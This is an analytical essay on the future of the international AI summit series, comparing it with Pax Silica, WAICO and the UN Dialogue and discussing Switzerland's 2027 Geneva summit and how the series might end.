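The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of computer chips, AI and rare earths. It grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, and 34 other countries joined the United States in a statement favouring growth in AI. Some participants at Brookings worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would further divide AI governance into two camps.

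That division is not complete. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, and three weeks later its president attended the opening of the Shanghai conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Governments like Kazakhstan's, which can take part in both groups, would lose little if the AI summits moved to Shanghai. But the United States, its close allies and most of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments would almost certainly stay away. Of the candidate forums, WAICO would damage the series' mix of participants most.

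### The case for ending the series

Officials who work on AI have many meetings to attend besides the AI summit series. In about six weeks in 2026, there were the G7 in Évian, the Pax Silica summit in Washington, the UN Dialogue, ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on the information society in Geneva, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and a meeting of digital ministers from Asia and the Pacific. Large governments can send different people to each meeting, but small ones have to choose which to attend, and each new forum makes that choice harder.

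The subjects overlap as well. New Delhi's main subjects were access to AI and its economic benefits, which are close to the UN co-chairs' first two areas of agreement. The UN has brought 163 delegations together on those subjects and plans to do so again. Another voluntary text on access from a summit of 90 or 100 countries adds little to this, even if it is good.

Merging the series into the UN would not automatically solve the problem of duplication, because the UN already has a great deal of it. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official told the Dialogue that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives to build countries' AI capacity, and that only 87 of these involved more than one body. If the summits joined the UN, their projects might simply add to these initiatives.

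Money is a weaker argument. The roughly 6 million francs planned for Geneva is a small sum for a national government, and part of the benefit is domestic publicity that it would otherwise have to buy. The loss of ministers' and negotiators' time is more serious, because they might have used it on a text with more substance.

Ending the series would mainly remove the summits themselves, which set deadlines for new promises and give leaders a chance to meet company executives. The International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes have their own staff and could continue, and California's law on company frameworks does not depend on a summit.

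The series' best-known critics have not asked for it to end. Hickok and colleagues want to reform the summits. Velasco warned that the series would struggle without a clear purpose and then proposed one. People who write about the summits tend to attend them, so the lack of calls to end the series may reflect who chooses to comment more than whether it should continue.

### A purpose that no other forum has

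Velasco proposed a niche in which the series would give companies and civil society a substantial role, concentrate on advanced AI, and tie its agenda closely to the work of the AI safety institutes. She suggested that the summits could help the institutes agree on shared research priorities, ways to exchange data and common tests. They might later support a joint plan for responding quickly to new risks. Broader subjects could still appear, but they would not displace these tasks.

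The first part was an advantage when she wrote this, shortly before the Paris summit, but it is less of one now. The UN Dialogue included more than 1,000 outside organisations, and the G7 has shown that it can invite executives. In July 2026 ITU also launched the AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members and brings together heads of state and executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. The governments Brookings names as members include Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore, but not the United States or China.

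The series has itself given up much of the other two parts. Advanced AI was not the main subject in Paris or New Delhi, and none of the hosts from 2026 to 2028 belongs to the network of safety institutes. By Velasco's standard, then, the summits have been losing their purpose, both because other forums have copied what made the series unusual and because the hosts have moved towards subjects that other forums already cover.

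The series' one remaining advantage is that no other forum in the table has recently brought the United States, China and the leading companies together at a senior level and produced a text that both governments endorsed. The UN Dialogue comes closest, but its participants do not endorse a common text. The G20 lacks the companies, and China is not a member of the G7.

The series can also act quickly. More than 21 months passed between the adoption of the Global Digital Compact and the Dialogue's first session, and the AI series held two full summits in that time. A host needs no vote to put a new risk on the agenda, and governments that agree on a response can announce it without waiting for the rest. If a model showed a dangerous ability, a host could invite ministers and company executives to discuss it before the next scheduled summit. The UN could also hold an emergency meeting, but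 companies would have no formal part in deciding its outcome.

Separate forums also have a more general benefit. One speaker on the Dialogue's second day pointed out that many important innovations in governing the internet had come from outside the UN, and that the UN had found ways to work with them. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador, made a similar case by comparing AI to engines. Both arguments support having several forums, but they do not show that this series has to be one of them.

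The argument for keeping the summits therefore depends on how hosts use them. There is no obvious substitute for a summit where the host asks American and Chinese companies to explain their safety frameworks with both governments present. The UN could replace another broad summit on prosperity and access, since it now covers those subjects with more countries. Geneva's two priorities leave room for either kind of summit. But the US and Chinese governments might refuse the first kind, which would make the series' one remaining advantage largely theoretical.

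### Coordinating dates and places

The Swiss have chosen something between independence and merger. Their summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 falls just under seven weeks after the UN Dialogue in New York and overlaps with AI for Good, which runs from 21 to 25 June at the same venue, Palexpo, according to the Social Science Research Council's *2027 AI for Good Global Summit*. In 2026 the UN Dialogue took place there back to back with AI for Good, so the Geneva summit will in effect take the Dialogue's slot.

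Albert Rösti announced the dates at the Dialogue, where he spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group that promotes human rights on the internet. He said Switzerland wanted to connect rule-making, science, technology and practical uses more closely, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). At the Zurich workshop that began the Swiss consultation, the organisers asked participants for ideas coordinated "across parallel initiatives", according to ICT4Peace (2026).

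The order of the meetings could be useful. The UN's scientific panel will publish its next report in time for the New York session, which gives the Swiss several weeks to choose findings for ministers and companies to discuss. At about the same time, the Dialogue's co-chairs are due to look for common ground on priorities. One of them is Jihoon Cha, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, whose government has hosted both an AI summit and meetings of the safety institutes. If the co-chairs find broad support for a project such as reporting serious AI incidents, the Geneva summit could ask willing governments and companies to start it. They could report the result to the General Assembly in time for its review of the Compact.

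This division of labour would suit both forums. The UN would find out what most countries want, and the summit would let a smaller group act on part of it. Velasco had recommended something similar, in which the series would form formal partnerships with other initiatives and design its agendas to build on their work. Dividing the work this way would also answer some of the criticism about legitimacy, since the smaller group would be working on a subject that the wider membership had helped choose.

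Sharing a venue has more practical benefits. AI for Good and the information society forum together drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries in 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Delegations from ITU's member states attended AI for Good for free that year. A small country could therefore send one team to both events and pay for only one trip to Geneva.

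There is some risk that AI for Good, the larger event, will absorb the Swiss summit. The ITU presentation already marks the summit, beside the UN Dialogue, on a chart of AI for Good's growing attendance. It also calls the summit the "Swiss AI Action Summit", although "AI Action Summit" was France's name for a different meeting. Visitors who spend a week among the robots and national pavilions at Palexpo may not notice where one event ends and the other begins. That would matter more for a summit than for an exhibition, because people need to know which government promised what.

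So far the coordination covers dates and places, and no published plan links the agendas. It will also be difficult to repeat. Switzerland helps to organise AI for Good and is home to many UN agencies, while the UAE would have to bring participants to a separate event in 2028. If the General Assembly renews the Dialogue and keeps to the alternating pattern, the UN session that year will be back in Geneva, without the summit. The UAE could still coordinate on substance by asking the UN co-chairs and the Swiss which subjects they had left unfinished. This would take more effort than sharing a venue but would probably achieve more.

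### How the series would end

Nobody has the authority to close the AI summit series, because the governments that attend do not belong to an organization they could dissolve. By contrast, the General Assembly can end the UN Dialogue by declining to continue it, and the members of GPAI could approve its merger with the OECD. The summit series would end if no government offered to host the next summit.

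The series could end gradually. If fewer leaders came, a summit would bring the host less prestige and fewer investors, and the next candidate's finance ministry would find it harder to justify the cost. That country might offer a ministers' meeting or a day at an existing conference instead. Each government could make a reasonable decision about its own budget without any of them deciding that the series should stop. Switzerland's bid, for example, depended on its fundraising, which was unrelated to whether the world needed AI summits.

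If the series ended, outsiders might take years to be sure. The gap between summits has already reached 16 months, and France and India both opened theirs later than they had first suggested. If the UAE's summit closed in 2028 with no next host named, officials could plausibly say for another year or two that talks were continuing. Outsiders couldn't tell from the lack of a host whether governments had lost interest or were only slow. Any government could restart the series later by inviting the others and calling its meeting the next AI summit.

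If the series ended quietly, companies that had promised something "by the next summit" would no longer have a deadline, and no official would be responsible for passing India's or Switzerland's unfinished projects to someone else. A host that suspected its summit might be the last could prevent much of this by putting calendar dates in its texts and naming an organisation with permanent staff to receive the results. The UAE would lose nothing by doing this in 2028, even if Japan or another government then offered to host in 2029.
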